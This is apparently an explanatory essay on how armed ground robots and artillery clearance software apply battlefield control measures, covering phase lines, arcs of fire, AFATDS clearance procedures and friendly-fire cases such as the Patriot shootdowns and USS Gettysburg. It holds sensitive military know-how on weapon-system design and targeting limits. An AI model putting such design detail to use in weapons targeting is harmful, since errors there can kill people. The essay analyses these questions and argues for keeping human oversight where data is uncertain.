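A halt point is harder to store because a message changes its status. If BLUE spans only part of the keep-in area, the planned route may go around its end, and the robot will then reach the village without triggering the hold. Engineers can prevent this by storing all the ground beyond BLUE as a keep-out area that opens when the hold is released.

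The gun needs separate limits, since a robot at its limit of advance can still fire past that line. The simplest limit is a permitted arc, such as the bearings from 330 degrees through north to 30 degrees. Suppose a friendly squad is 600 metres from the robot at a bearing of 35 degrees, outside the arc. If the robot withdraws 150 metres due south, the squad's bearing becomes 28 degrees, which is inside it. The software should store the arc as an area on the ground and recalculate the bearings whenever the robot moves. The limits should also account for the ground behind the target, because a bullet fired at a target inside the area may fly on for kilometres.

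### When the release never arrives

"Hold at BLUE until released" is a restriction with no end time, so a lost release leaves the robot at BLUE indefinitely. The robot also has to tell whether the commander has not released it or the release message was jammed. A short "still waiting" signal sent to the robot every few seconds would help. The robot holds as long as it receives the signal. If the signal stops, the robot treats its link as lost and follows the rule its operators set for that case.

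Holding is the safest choice for friendly troops, who expect the robot to be at the stream. But it leaves the robot in the open, and the squad may not get the machine-gun support it was counting on. On active parts of the Ukrainian front, ground robots usually last only three or four missions, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026).

If the robot withdraws, it may survive, but it gives up ground and exposes the squad's flank. It may also meet the platoon's second wave coming forward, and soldiers who see an armed vehicle driving towards them at dawn may shoot it.

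A robot that continues past a phase line without receiving a release maintains the attack's momentum if the release was sent but lost. If the commander was deliberately withholding the release, the robot drives into its own side's mortar fire or towards the squad.

An armed robot should hold for a set time and then withdraw by a route that the troops behind it keep clear, because a wrong advance can kill people, which is worse than the expense of losing a robot. But a robot carrying a wounded soldier to the rear should usually continue, because the ground ahead is friendly and the soldier may die if the robot holds.

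Under the Army's rules for defensive positions, a commander told to "defend" a position may decide to move off it, but one told to "retain" it needs to know the specific conditions under which he may leave. A robot without a communications link needs those conditions whether it is ordered to "defend" or "retain" the position.

### Boundaries along roads, rivers and walls

The Army wants boundaries to follow features that soldiers can identify. It also says that a boundary should not split responsibility for a road, river or railway, which are among the easiest to identify. A staff can meet both requirements by drawing the boundary along the edge of a road, so that one unit is responsible for all of it. The neighbouring unit's robots then cannot use the road unless somebody gives them a corridor.

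If the staff draws the boundary between two units down the middle of a road six metres wide, a robot has three metres to drive in. A shell crater two metres wide in its half leaves one metre, which is too narrow. The planner finds no permitted route, and the robot stops on an open road. A human driver would steer round the crater and watch for oncoming traffic. Including the whole road in both units' keep-in areas would solve this, provided that each robot reports before it enters and both units know who is there.

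When a boundary follows a river, it matters which unit has the bridge, because a robot that may drive up to the water but not onto the bridge cannot cross. In a town, the boundary may be a wall with a friendly squad on each side. The exception that allows direct fire across a boundary at an identified enemy is risky here, because a heavy machine gun can shoot through brick and the robot's camera cannot show who is behind the wall. The robot's software should forbid fire across the wall unless the neighbouring unit has agreed.

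### Crossing a line to survive

A driver waiting at a phase line who sees an attack drone coming will head for the nearest cover, even if it is 40 metres beyond the line, and report the move afterwards. But other people rely on him to stay behind the line. The Army warns that units leaving their infiltration lane risk being hit by friendly fire, because the staff coordinates only the fires that affect the lane.

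Engineers can make a line hard, so that the robot never plans a route across it, or soft, so that crossing carries a high penalty. Suppose the penalty is 2,000 points for crossing and 50 points for each second spent under drone attack. The robot will hold for 40 seconds, until the two penalties are equal, and then cross the line to take cover. The platoon leader may never have seen these numbers, so a soft line gives part of the decision to whoever set them.

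A hard line is better for most robots because the commander can accept losing the machine. When he cannot, as when it carries a casualty, he can mark shelters beyond the line in advance and have the staff keep fires off them.

US policy gives commanders another reason to limit where armed robots go. Under the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles are exempt from senior review if they target equipment rather than people. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a supply robot could therefore carry an autonomous cannon and fight if it wandered near enemy tanks. A limit of advance well short of the tanks would prevent most such fights.

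### Armed robots in Ukraine and in trials

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the January figure, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs.

Armed ground robots have both attacked and defended positions. Meduza's *Bots on the ground* (2025) describes one firing on Russian positions while an aerial drone guided its shots. In summer 2025, a robot with a 12.7 mm machine gun held an intersection for 45 days. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), drones overhead detected Russian movement and passed targets to a remote operator. Army Recognition's *Ukraine uses ground robots and drones to capture Russian positions* reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's April 2026 announcement that ground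 robots and drones had captured a position by themselves.

The evidence for the largest reported attack is weaker. Russian sources say that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against positions near Lyman in autumn 2026 and that drones stopped them. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed this by 6 November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026).

People controlled most of these machines from a distance, and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes autonomy as limited to specific tasks. A Ukrainian tank officer, call sign Afghan, said in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline that robots could move and detect the enemy by themselves but an operator decided when to fire. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Machine Gun Robot Takes on Russian Assault and Wins* credits the Droid TW-7.62 with features for autonomous "detection, tracking, and engagement",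 but Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes the same maker's software only as helping operators spot the enemy. Neither account shows a robot firing without an operator's decision.

Autonomous driving is further along. In October 2026 the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported that a supply robot had driven itself for 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre route, while an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. UNIAN nevertheless reported in *The world's first unmanned combat mission* that the robot had no human help. According to InternetUA, AI can currently handle only 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes on average, because of rough terrain and obstacles. Katola (2026) describes another operation in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, relying on the manufacturer Tencore's claim that AI was used on the route.

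US Army trials also kept people in control. In July 2024 a platoon used two control vehicles to steer four robots and found that it needed a third control vehicle, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024). In an earlier trial reported by MilitarySpot, soldiers controlled robots at up to 2,000 metres but struggled to reach that distance in dense forest. C4ISRNET's *Robots in the ranks* describes an experimental company that has put a line of armed robots ahead of its foremost troops.

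None of these accounts describes a keep-in area, a keep-out area, a halt point with a release message or a permitted arc of fire in a robot's software. Armies and manufacturers may have such functions without publishing them. The closest published example is the Lava robot's route. According to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026), another vehicle scanned the route first, and the operator could adjust the robot's path and set its speed on particular stretches. This keeps the robot near a known path for navigation, but the article does not describe what it would do at a phase line.

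The operator of a remotely driven robot can see the lines on his map and stop the robot, but only while the link works. The US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, under guidance dated 1 October 2026 and summarised in The National Law Review.

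## Software that clears fires

Armies began using computers for part of the work of clearing fires in the 1990s. These systems compare a planned shot with the coordination measures, aircraft and friendly units in their records, and a person usually still approves the result. Any weapon that clears its own fires would have to make the same comparisons from the same kind of records.

### Clearance by hand

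With paper maps and voice radio, the request to shell the mortar carrier behind the barn reaches the brigade as a six-digit grid reference, 104080, and a short description. A sergeant reads it back and plots it. He lays a ruler from the gun to the target, checks whether it crosses anything drawn on the plastic sheets over the map, and draws a circle around the target to show the area the shell could affect. One officer calls the neighbouring brigade. Another gives the airspace staff the gun's position, the target and the highest point of the shell's path, and they find out which aircraft are nearby and either move them or refuse the request. Once both agree, the brigade tells the battery to fire.

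Each step relies on someone copying a number correctly. If the sergeant swaps two digits and plots 140080, his point is 3.6 kilometres too far east. The neighbour may then clear fire on an empty field, while the gun crew, who have the right grid, shell the barn when the neighbour's scouts are 200 metres from it.

Major Andrew Krumm, writing in the journal of the U.S. Field Artillery Association (2024), complains of "dreaded" twenty-minute drills to clear airspace, during which the target can disappear. In the same issue, Lieutenant Colonel Erick Buckner and three co-authors describe similar delays at the Army's National Training Center. Battalion fire support teams travel forward with the troops and are often too far away to send digital messages by radio, so they read each mission aloud and the brigade staff type it into a computer. When missions pile up, they take more than 30 minutes,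 and some targets escape attack. If one crew needs five minutes per mission and six arrive together, the last is not finished for half an hour, even if nobody makes a mistake. The twenty- and thirty-minute figures are officers' estimates from experience, and Krumm was arguing for a new system, so they show the rough size of the delay rather than an average.

### What the computer compares

The US Army's main artillery computer system is AFATDS. When the system was new, *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) presented it as a way to avoid "manual charts, floppy disk transfers, and long phone calls". A system that clears fires has to compare the target's location with stored areas, the shell's path with closed airspace, the shell's effects with friendly positions, and the time of the shot with the times when each measure is in effect.

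For a circular area, the program measures the distance from the centre to the target and reports a conflict if it is less than the area's radius plus the reach of the shell's effects. On the earlier map, the howitzer shot at the rocket launcher near the hospital fails this test, but the mortar shot passes by 5 metres. If the drone's fix on the launcher could be off by 20 metres, the program should add that to the sum, and the mortar shot then fails too. For an irregular area, programs commonly draw a straight line from the target to the edge of the map and count how often it crosses the area's outline. If the count is odd, the target is inside.

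Checking the shell's path takes more calculation. A simple program compares only the highest point of the path, about 1,200 metres for the captain's shot at the enemy howitzer, with the airspace closed anywhere along it. If the ceiling of the helicopter corridor were lowered from 1,220 metres to 600, the shell would cross the corridor at between 1,020 and 850 metres, at least 250 metres above the ceiling. The simple program would still report a conflict because it does not calculate the shell's height at each point. A program that does would find no conflict, unless the staff had added one of the thousand-foot (300-metre) buffers that Krumm wants to abolish.

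Recorded positions of friendly units go out of date between reports. If a patrol was 600 metres from the target when it last reported, ten minutes ago, it could have walked 670 metres since then at 4 kilometres an hour and now be beside the target. A vehicle at 30 kilometres an hour could have gone 5 kilometres. A program that measures from the last reported position will find a gap of 600 metres in both cases. A more careful program would draw around each unit a circle that grows until the unit reports again, and would stop many more missions.

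The software has to check the time of the last impact as well as the first. If a battery fires for three minutes and its first shell lands just before a kill box closes, most of its shells will land after the box has closed.

### Warnings and stops

When AFATDS finds a conflict, the mission doesn't necessarily end. Hughes's article, on the website of ALSSA (the current name of the centre that writes the services' shared manuals), describes a missile whose path crosses an air corridor. AFATDS shows the operator an amber warning, which means that he must coordinate. He accepts the mission, and the system sends a message to the Army's liaison team at the air operations centre. An operator there presses a handshake icon on the screen, and approves or denies the request.

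That amber warning means the operator should ask the people who control the airspace, an answer that a plain yes-or-no rule lacks. AFATDS also shows the operator when a target violates a restrictive measure. In Hughes's example, a human decision, the liaison team's denial, would stop the missile.

Units can set a stricter procedure. In a 2024 training rotation, the platoon fire direction centre in Lieutenant Jerard Stoegbauer's unit, the small team that calculates firing data for the guns, entered each target into AFATDS and went ahead only if the target broke no measure. The brigade's counterfire cell, which directs fire against enemy guns, took over targets short of the coordinated fire line and worked with other fire support staff to clear the ground. For targets beyond the fire support coordination line, another command post looked for a weapon belonging to a higher headquarters. A mission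 with the same software finding could therefore go ahead, be held or be passed to someone else, depending on what the unit had decided beforehand.

### Faster links and newer systems

Stoegbauer reports that his unit processed missions against enemy guns a third faster than the average for visiting units over two years. Its radars tracked incoming shells and calculated where they came from. That location normally passes through the brigade and a controlling headquarters before it reaches a battery, but Stoegbauer's operators sent it straight to the platoon's fire direction centre, often by voice radio, and copied in the counterfire cell. Most of the gain seems to have come from removing relays, since the unit used the same clearance software, AFATDS, as other units. The comparison is loose because the average includes brigades that fought in different conditions.

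The fast link between radar and battery gets rounds fired sooner only where permissive measures already cover the ground. Tellado and Woods treat the link and the measures as a single arrangement. Without the measures, the battery gets the enemy gun's location within seconds but then waits while somebody clears the ground by voice.

Another brigade fitted its main fire support posts with satellite internet terminals later in 2024, and Buckner and his co-authors report a record number of missions for the training centre. Staff could send missions with a few clicks instead of reading them aloud. They also credit the extra bandwidth with "more accurate databases", because posts could share changes to control measures more easily. Buckner commanded the artillery battalion involved. The article gives no processing times, and neither he nor Stoegbauer says how many missions their units cleared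 in error, which matters as much as the time saved.

The links can also fail outright. At an exercise in Poland in 2024, a US rocket battalion planned to place its command team beside a division headquarters and support it with simulated fires. The division's network was already overloaded and the battalion's fire direction centre never connected, so its leaders turned to static displays and interviews for journalists.

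People make larger claims for the systems meant to follow AFATDS or work alongside it. One of these is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds to gather sensor data and manage targets. The best-known figure for it comes from Georgetown University researchers, who reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell of some 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That figure compares exercises with a war, and it measures how many targets a staff can handle, not how reliably the staff keeps shells away from its own troops.

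The Army's Next Generation Command and Control project aims to put data from the Army's separate staff systems in one place, and a prototype reached the 4th Infantry Division in 2025. That September, an internal Army memo rated an early version a very high security risk, partly because the Army could not control which data each user saw. Officials later said they had dealt with the problems. For clearing fires, a single store of data would remove many mismatches between systems, but an error in it would reach every battery at once.

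Ukrainian volunteers began developing Kropyva, which puts a map and a firing calculator on a tablet, after the war started in 2014. The defence ministry's Delta gathers reports of both sides' positions on one shared map. Both tools shorten the plotting that a sergeant would otherwise do with a ruler. A gunner can rely on them for clearance only if their maps show friendly units and current restrictions.

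### What "cleared" proves

When the software reports no conflict, it has found none in the data it holds. Ground that looks empty on the screen may be empty, or somebody may have failed to enter what is there. Most possible errors are in the data, since the geometry is easy to get right.

The program can't detect a conflict with a unit missing from its data, such as a patrol with a dead radio or a recovery vehicle that its own staff forgot to plot. The growing circle described above doesn't help, because the program has no last position to draw it around. Staff can catch some of these cases by comparing the units on the screen with a list of those that should be there, and a computer could do the same before each mission. Neither would find a unit that nobody has told the brigade about.

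The measure stored in a unit's computer may be out of date. Suppose a brigade has advanced, and at 16:00 its division moves the coordinated fire line from 12 to 16 kilometres north. A rocket unit misses the update. At 16:20 it finds a target at 14 kilometres north, its computer places the target beyond the line, and the crew fires without checking for friendly troops, although the brigade's troops are now there. In 1991, when new lines travelled as written orders, the 3rd Armored Division received one four hours late. Digital messages travel much faster, but a unit that is out of contact keeps the old line, and its screen may not show that the line is out of date.

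Two systems may also use different coordinate systems. Modern War Institute's *Coalition Fires Quick-Reference* (2025), a checklist apparently written for a fictional officer, covers passing Polish and British fire data into AFATDS, the American system. The officer must find out which coordinate system each export uses, and stop and convert if it is a national one such as Britain's OSGB36. In Britain, the same latitude and longitude mark points roughly 100 metres apart in OSGB36 and in WGS-84, the worldwide system. Without the conversion, a 500-metre no-fire area around a British hospital could sit 100 metres too far east in AFATDS. A target 480 metres west of the hospital, inside the real area, would then measure 580 metres away. Even with 50 metres added for the shell's effects, AFATDS would find no conflict, while the British computer would report one.

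The checklist creates a subtler risk by setting the security filter between the networks to pass mission data and block free text. If a British staff officer types "school reopened, do not fire before 16:00" in a comment instead of drawing an area, the American battery gets the target without the warning. Commanders have good reasons for such filters, so any restriction that should stop a shot has to be sent as a coordination measure.

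Measures also lose meaning when each service has its own types. In June 2010, a working group of US and coalition specialists in fires and airspace agreed to cut the number of airspace measures and sort coordination measures into new categories, according to ALSSA. Having fewer types reduces the chance of translation errors between systems. Gaps between systems can still last long after everyone has agreed on the wording, as with the kill box code that one program adopted and another never did.

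As a simple safeguard, each computer could send the version number of its list of measures with every mission. If the numbers differ, the receiving computer could hold the mission until the lists match. This wouldn't reveal a patrol missing from both lists, and it would delay some urgent missions because of a change 50 kilometres away, unless the computers compared only the measures near the shot.

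### Removing the human approver

Krumm wants software to take over most of the airspace decision. He would model it on the software that warns satellite operators of possible collisions, some of which is moving towards avoiding them automatically, with people informed rather than in charge. Artillery computers, or even the shells, would calculate the probability of hitting an aircraft and compare it with a risk that commanders had accepted in advance. The gain would be largest when an enemy battery is shelling friendly troops, because a twenty-minute wait for clearance then kills people too. Sending targets to the computer digitally would also prevent people from swapping two digits of a grid reference when copying it onto a map.

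The problem is harder than the satellite comparison suggests. Operators can predict most orbits days ahead from tracking data, but a helicopter pilot can turn at any moment, and a small drone may not appear on any screen. Krumm's probabilities would be only as good as the aircraft positions used to calculate them. When those positions are recent, his method still improves on fixed buffers, which stay the same size whether an aircraft last reported 10 seconds or 10 minutes ago.

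The first argument for keeping a person in the clearance process is that the database is incomplete. The neighbouring brigade's duty officer may have heard that a patrol's radio has died, or that an ambulance convoy is about to leave. Nobody enters most of this information in time, and much of it comes out only because someone calls and asks.

That argument fails if the approver looks only at the computer's answer. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, published an article in 2026 on officers who have 90 seconds to approve targets recommended by AI. It cites reporting by *+972 Magazine*, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that operators in Gaza approved recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact" and said its systems support human analysts. Choosing a target is a harder judgment than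 checking a shot for conflicts, so the comparison is only partial. But the person clearing a shot is under similar pressure, because the computer's answer is usually right and he has little time to find out when it isn't.

Suppose one in 500 missions that the software passes would endanger friendly troops. An approver who clicks through all 500 adds delay and catches nothing. Making a three-minute call about each one would take him 25 hours to find the one dangerous mission. Now suppose nearly all the danger lies in the 100 missions closest to boundaries and friendly units. Calling about only those would take five hours, spread over several people, and would still have a good chance of finding the dangerous mission.

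The Cove's proposals have a similar aim. One would require a second person to approve any action above a set level of risk, with a limit on the delay this may add. Another would have a legal officer check whether the target is lawful using evidence "independent of the AI". For clearance, that evidence would come from a source that did not supply the computer's data, such as a drone's camera or a call to the neighbouring unit's duty officer. A third would have the operator read out the system's confidence and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledge each item. A fire support officer could likewise read out how old the nearest friendly position report is and which version of the measures is in force. This would take a few seconds and draw attention to the facts most likely to be wrong.

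The evidence supports removing the human approver from some missions but not others. If the target is an enemy gun 10 kilometres beyond the coordinated fire line, and the computers hold matching coordination measures and fresh aircraft positions, a tired officer's click adds very little, and a supervisor who can stop the battery would do as well. Short of that line, or within a few hundred metres of a boundary, an approver with a radio can still find out things nobody has entered into the computers. If the records are old or the link is down, the software should treat the mission as uncleared and send it to the approver, even if he needs twenty minutes to clear it.

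## Friendly fire from wrong, late or misread measures

When a crew kills people on its own side, military investigators reconstruct what the crew could see and which orders it had received. Their findings show how control measures fail in practice. They also make it possible to test whether a machine that followed the stored measure without exception would have prevented the deaths, caused the same ones or caused more.

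The table shows several ways a measure can fail, pairing a version of the captain and barn example with a real case for each.

| What went wrong | In the captain's case | Real case | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure in the wrong place | The staff draws a no-fire circle around the wrong barn | Tornado over Kuwait, 2003 | 2 |
| Measure out of date | The scouts have moved since the staff drew the circle | Marines at Nasiriyah, 2003 | Up to 10 |
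| Measure never arrived | The message about the circle does not get through | Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994 | 26 |
| Measure or position misread | A sergeant plots 140080 instead of 104080 | Bomb near Kandahar, 2001 | 3 Americans, several Afghans |
| Measure right, target misidentified | The "mortar carrier" is the neighbour's recovery vehicle | F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | 1 |
| Measure right, target misidentified | As above | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | None |

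Most of these cases involved several failures at once, and the table lists each under the one it illustrates best.

### A bomb on its own controllers

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller directing strikes on Taliban positions north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, changed the battery in his satellite navigation receiver. A defence official later told the press that the receiver came back on showing its own position, which the controller took for the target's. A B-52 bomber dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the coordinates he sent, killing three American soldiers and several Afghan fighters allied with them.

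The bomb flew where it was directed, and its precision made the mistake worse, since an unguided bomb from that height might well have missed. But a computer could have prevented the deaths by comparing the target with the controller's own position and blocking the request if the two were too close. The same kind of check would have helped in January 1991 if the pilots who attacked Marines near the Saudi border had misjudged which side of the line they were on.

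The check would need an override. Troops about to be overrun sometimes call fire onto their own position, and a machine that always blocked such fire would leave them without help.

### Two helicopters on the wrong code

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Friendly aircraft had to use a different transponder code inside the zone than outside it, but the helicopter crews did not know this and were using the outside code. The F-15 pilots got no lasting friendly reply to their electronic challenges, flew past to look at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi gunships.

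In this case the shooters had received the measure, but the people it was meant to protect had not. A machine that enforced it exactly would have detected two aircraft with the wrong code in a closed zone. If that met its criteria for a hostile target, it would have fired without even the visual check.

The crew of the radar aircraft controlling the zone had the Black Hawks on their screens but did not warn the fighters. A warning could have saved the helicopters. A machine connected to those screens could have held fire, but only if its designers had made a friendly label on another aircraft's display override a missing identification code.

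### Marines north of the canal

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American A-10 ground-attack jets fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The company had crossed a canal ahead of the rest of its battalion. The Marine controller who cleared the attack believed that no friendly troops were in front of him.

Eighteen Marines died in the fighting there. Investigators attributed eight of the deaths to enemy fire and could not determine what killed the other ten. They blamed poor communications and a battle plan that changed during the fighting, and found that the pilots had acted properly given what they knew, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004).

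A machine told that all the ground north of the canal was open would have attacked too. It might also have attacked for longer, because a link too poor to carry news of the company's position may be too poor to carry an order to stop. Software trained to recognise the Marines' amphibious carriers, which look little like Iraqi vehicles, might have noticed what the pilots missed. That protection would have come from checking the target, because the stored measure was wrong.

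### A return route within reach of friendly missiles

Before dawn on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down one of two British Tornado jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The jet had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres). The battery had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and showed it heading straight for the battery.

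The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One concerns a misplaced measure. The Tornado's crew followed the published speed and height for returning to the base, but the planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the arcs their missiles could cover. If they had, the aircraft might have taken a different route.

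Coalition aircraft used both encrypted identification codes and simpler unencrypted ones. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The unencrypted codes had never reached the battery, so nobody had loaded them into its equipment. The unit's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, and the unit could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery.

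The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because its programmers had based them on every such missile in the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. A descending jet with no transponder reply met all the criteria. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The British and American authorities agreed that the crew had fired in what it believed was self-defence and within its rules of engagement, but they weighed the causes differently. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributes the mistaken identification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry treats the transponder as one of several factors, along with American criteria, training and procedures. The British account is more convincing, because transponders fail in every war and a sound system should not depend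 on every one of them working.

The computer had applied its stored criteria exactly. If it had also fired automatically, the result would have been the same, and the best remaining chance of avoiding it, that the crew might wait, would have been lost. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's classification would probably have changed with its flight path if the crew had waited to fire.

A battery programmed with the return procedure could have recognised the Tornado as an aircraft flying at the published speed and height. But a real anti-radiation missile that happened to match the procedure would then have been more likely to reach the battery.

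### Two batteries that agreed

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 was returning to its carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence, based on Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected what it thought was a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered two launches.

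If each battery mislabeled one jet in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about the same jet one time in a million. But both batteries used the same type of radar and software, so a flight path that one mislabeled could easily be mislabeled by the other. Their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Central Command's summary does not explain why both were wrong.

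The limit on what Patriot could attack was sensible. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no general air defence role in the invasion. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The crews in both cases believed that they were within these limits. A machine enforcing the limits exactly would also have fired, because its own classification made each jet a permitted target. A limit on the class of target can be no more reliable than the equipment and people that classify the target.

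### What the investigators found about Patriot

The Board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

The Board identified three weaknesses behind the incidents. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share a common picture of the air, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. The Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require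 such a design, but the war in Iraq involved about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles.

With so many friendly flights and so few engagements, even a small error rate was dangerous. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on the system's human side (Hawley, 2007), counts only 11 engagements by American batteries, so the two mistakes made up 18 per cent of them. To keep mistakes below 1 per cent of shots, the batteries would have had to misjudge fewer than one friendly flight in 450,000. The true error rate was somewhat higher than one in 20,000, since not every flight passed within reach of a battery.

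Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that the system misclassified aircraft and missiles. Software updates did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training never covered it. He describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", strengthened by Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined.

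As engineers added automation to Patriot, the crew's job changed from operating the weapon to supervising it. Hawley argues that the Army never adjusted its training, procedures or choice of personnel to match. It often put inexperienced soldiers in the positions that controlled engagements, and drilled them in routines when the job called for judgment. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

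The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, and training that included surprises. Hawley's team had recommended much the same a month earlier. This is sound advice, but it would not have been enough for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because that crew already had the final decision and lacked information from outside the battery. The British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft. An operator who has more control but no evidence besides the computer's is mostly approving what he sees on the screen.

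### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to protect the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drone and cruise missile attacks by Houthi forces in Yemen. In the early hours of 22 December, the cruiser fired two missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s as they came back to land. The first destroyed a jet, and both its crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

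Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) takes the sequence of events from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The staff had sent out an air defence brief without full approval, and it did not reach every unit involved. Strike jets were reassigned to hunt incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain enough that he called his superiors. The data network that shares aircraft positions between ships and jets had failed for about three hours that evening. Later, the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They had tagged the two jets as "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles.

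The ship's identification system was also faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch that took over while the jets were returning did not know about the fault. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

The strike group's legal officer was the first to notice a problem, when he saw friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a halt for almost five minutes. Crews ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire.

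The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge decisions forcefully enough and a lack of cohesion in the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier. But one Navy officer told The War Zone that the identification fault affected other ships, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident.

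A machine with the same inputs would have detected unidentified objects approaching the carrier during a missile attack. If its settings let it attack unknown objects, it would have fired at both jets and perhaps at the third, which the crew spared. Software that tests its own identification system could have avoided one human failure, losing track of a fault when the watch changed. A rule to hold automatic fire whenever that system was down would then have saved the jet, but it would also have left the carrier less protected while real missiles might have been on the way. A better rule might apply only to the carrier's landing approach and require a voice check before the ship fires there.

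### Three F-15s over Kuwait

U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E strike aircraft on the morning of 2 March, during the American war with Iran. All six crew ejected and survived. At the time, Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

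Later reports suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the three F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles. Central Command declined to confirm this. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data still listed all three as friendly-fire losses in September.

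None of these accounts establishes whether a measure was wrong, late or misread, so the case does not yet belong in any row of the table. If a single pilot fired all three missiles, he probably made one mistake about the whole group of aircraft. A machine that had misclassified the group would be just as likely to attack all of it.

### Human error and the people who caught mistakes

People who want machines to enforce limits can point to a human mistake in almost every case. A controller misread his receiver, two fighter pilots mistook American helicopters for Iraqi ones, and the cruiser's captain fired despite having enough information to hold fire. The general who commissioned Hawley's study was worried about Patriot operators' "lack of vigilance". Software does not get tired or assume that everyone has landed, and it can compare each target with every recorded friendly position before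 each shot. That comparison alone would have prevented the friendly fire near Kandahar.

Hawley warns against putting too much of the blame on the operators. He says they did what the Army had trained them to do, and he traces their mistakes to earlier decisions by designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders. Removing the operators would leave those decisions in place. The computer would still use the broad criteria that classified a Tornado as a missile, with no operator there to question them.

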